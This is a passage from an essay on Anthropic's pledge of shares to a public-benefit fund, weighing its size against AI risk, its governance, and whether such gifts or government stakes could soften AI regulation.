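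The size of the fund doesn't depend on the size of the risk. In October, at the latest private price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $50 billion. A month later it was worth $70 billion, but not because anyone thought Anthropic's models had become 40% more dangerous. If the company spent a year making its models safer and its share price stayed the same, it would owe the fund the same amount. A disaster would probably sink the share price, so the fund would lose value when people most needed help. The same is true of the founders' shares and of any government stake made up of AI shares.

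Anthropic's fund also gives the public no say in the company. The fund's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, while the trust elects a majority of the board. The board decides how to spend the fund until it approves separate rules. Four managers then take over: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, their co-founder Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust. The people exposed to the risk did not choose any of the four, though Shah, who also runs a health charity that works in poorer countries, may spend the money very well.

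The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A private foundation must normally pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, but a company like this doesn't have to, and it discloses less. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, who said in October that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic partly addressed this concern in November by contributing the shares, but it moved them into a company it owns, and people outside Anthropic benefit only when the fund gives something away.

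No promise in the table stops a government from banning a dangerous model. According to ABC News, Anthropic's own June proposals said that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophic harm. But a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, partly conflicted with that position. Mowshowitz, who thinks the bill had some good provisions, says it would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the episode better. There is no sign that Anthropic offered the fund in return for the bill. If it had, the answer to the first question would change, and the shares would look much more like payment for the bill.

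### About $207 per American

The fund would also be a very small payment for a serious risk. Shared equally among 340 million Americans, $70.3 billion comes to about $207 each. At the $10 million per life that Jones used, $207 is the price of about a one in 48,000 risk of death. The table repeats the calculation for everything Anthropic says it has dedicated to the public good, and then for the entire company.

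| What Anthropic would give | Value at $83 a share | Per American | Chance of death with the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% in the fund | $70 billion | $207 | 1 in 48,000 |
| The roughly 20% it counts as dedicated to the public good | $281 billion | $827 | 1 in 12,000 |
| The whole company | $1.4 trillion | $4,135 | 1 in 2,400 |

Some people at Anthropic put the danger from AI far above any of these figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), a column by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. At 10%, the expected harm is $1 million per American, or about 4,800 times the fund's value per person. Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry, so Anthropic would be responsible for only part of that harm. But even if its share were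 a hundredth, the fund would be worth about one-fiftieth of Anthropic's share of the expected harm to Americans.

The comparison covers only Americans. Spread over eight billion people, the fund comes to about $9 each. The risk is harder to price worldwide because the $10 million figure is American, and poorer people can pay much less for their safety, though their lives matter just as much.

The fund can't be called a fair price for a risk of one in 50,000, because nobody has asked Americans whether they would accept that risk for $207, and the fund may never pay most of them anything. Anthropic did not offer the shares as payment for this risk, so it would also be unfair to say it has underpaid. But anyone who defends the risk by pointing to the fund has to explain why such a small sum, which nobody calculated from the risk, should help justify it.

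### How a gift could still protect a company

A gift can change how people treat the giver even if nobody agreed to an exchange. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman suspects that a public fund would work this way. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), he argues that it may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

If every American received a yearly cheque from a fund that owned AI shares, a politician who proposed delaying a new model would in effect be proposing a smaller cheque, and the companies could say so in their advertisements. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising a larger one. This shows that voters can care a great deal about a payment once they are used to getting it, though not that the dividend has made Alaskans tolerate dangerous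 oil wells.

But if a fund earned 4% a year, an American's equal share of 5% of Anthropic would bring in about $8 annually, which is unlikely to change many votes. Half of Anthropic would bring in about $83, and half of every large AI company would bring in more. Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman discusses, is worth more than $390,000 per citizen. So his worry applies less to Anthropic's current fund than to the larger schemes that Sanders and others have proposed, even though Sanders wants to reduce the companies' power.

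Anthropic's fund would not easily buy off an American who did the arithmetic. If a safety law made the whole fund worthless, each person would lose $207 of public benefit. At $10 million per life, the law would still be worthwhile if it cut each person's chance of death by more than one in 48,000. But people would notice the missing cheque without seeing the disaster that the law prevented.

Other critics think the companies want goodwill. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that Anthropic was "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. He has a point about control, since the fund's shares carry no votes and Anthropic's leaders will spend the money. His criticism about disclosure may weaken if Anthropic keeps its promise to publish the rules and the report on its public benefit work.

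The timing gives this suspicion some support. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) gives the coming flotation and the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI as the background to the announcement. Four days before the announcement, according to 字母榜, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause the flotation, citing the company's own warnings about the technology. The column's writer asks in the title whether Anthropic is footing the bill for its talk of doom, and concludes that a real sense of responsibility and a wish for a better image could both be motives. Trump was more direct in June when he told reporters about AI companies giving something back to the public: "I think it'll make it very popular."

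A company's popularity doesn't determine whether it is wronging the people it endangers. But popularity can make it easier to get legal permission, or to avoid needing it, because legislators are slower to restrict a company that their voters like.

The gifts could also affect people inside the companies. The students in the factory survey were more willing to dump a chemical when they had paid the neighbour in advance. An engineer who knows that a fifth of the company will go to good causes might likewise feel less uneasy about releasing a model early, or might think that a delay would hurt the world's poor more than shareholders. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI developers, but it would be worth doing because an employee who has given away most of a fortune may find it especially hard to believe that the work is wrong.

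### When the regulator owns shares

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a regulatory conflict raised by the reported talks about a government stake. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain when the company's value rose and lose when a safety rule reduced it.

If the U.S. government owned 5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, officials might have to decide whether to delay its next model for six months of tests. If the delay would cut the share price by 10%, the government's stake would lose $7 billion in value, or about 0.1% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. The government already takes 21% of most corporate profits in tax, which gives it an interest in the success of every large company, so a 5% stake would make an existing conflict of interest somewhat worse.

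With a 50% stake, the same delay would cost the government $70 billion, and with half of several companies it might cost hundreds of billions. But if the shares carried votes, the government could use them to stop a dangerous model without passing a law. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on whether the officials voting the shares cared more about the model's dangers or about the money. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that Trump wanted a stake to make the American people rich, which suggests that he was thinking about the money.

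The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing nuclear technology from 1946, and it later had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety at the same time. Critics complained that it was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Norway still owns about two-thirds of its main oil company, Equinor, but a separate agency has overseen offshore safety since 2004. Public ownership therefore doesn't have to mean weak regulation, though the danger is greatest when one office both holds the shares and decides what the company may do.

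A fund could also sell the AI shares it received and buy a wide range of investments. Norway's fund owns small parts of thousands of foreign companies, so a Norwegian safety rule hardly affects its income. The fund OpenAI proposed in April would have some of this advantage because it would invest across many companies, but a fund that held only donated AI shares would have none. Zuckerman also notes economists' warning that a government already running a deficit would have to borrow to set up a wealth fund. That objection is weaker if companies donate the shares.

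Even a small stake would be objectionable if a company gave it to influence a particular decision, because the government would then be selling that decision.

### Money that is owed anyway

Supporters of the pledges can reply that AI companies ought to share their wealth whether or not their models are dangerous. Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Sanders argues instead that the companies made their products from other people's work. Both reasons would still apply if an AI system were perfectly safe.

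If this is right, an AI company could pay generous support to every worker it displaced and still have the same duty not to endanger them, because the support meets a separate obligation. Similarly, a factory owner whose lorries wear out the town's roads may owe the town for repairs. Paying settles what she owes for the roads, but it doesn't give her the right to fill the town with smoke.

This reply makes it harder to defend the weaker promises. People usually can't withdraw what they owe, and Amodei's talk of responsibility suggests a stronger commitment than the filing, which lets each founder cancel the pledge. The filing may only reflect legal caution, since a company that told investors the donations were certain could be sued if a founder changed course, and the founders could have a moral duty to give without a legal one. But if they think they owe the money, they could show it by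 making the pledge binding.

Refusing the money would not by itself protect anybody. If Anthropic closed its fund and kept the shares, its models would be just as dangerous, and fewer people would benefit from the shares. A charity that turned down a grant from the fund in protest would mainly hurt the people it serves.

The exception is when accepting the money changes what a government does. A legislature has little reason to refuse shares from an AI company as long as it remains willing to ban the company's next model. It should refuse them if the company wants something in return, such as a weaker law or a promise to leave that model alone.
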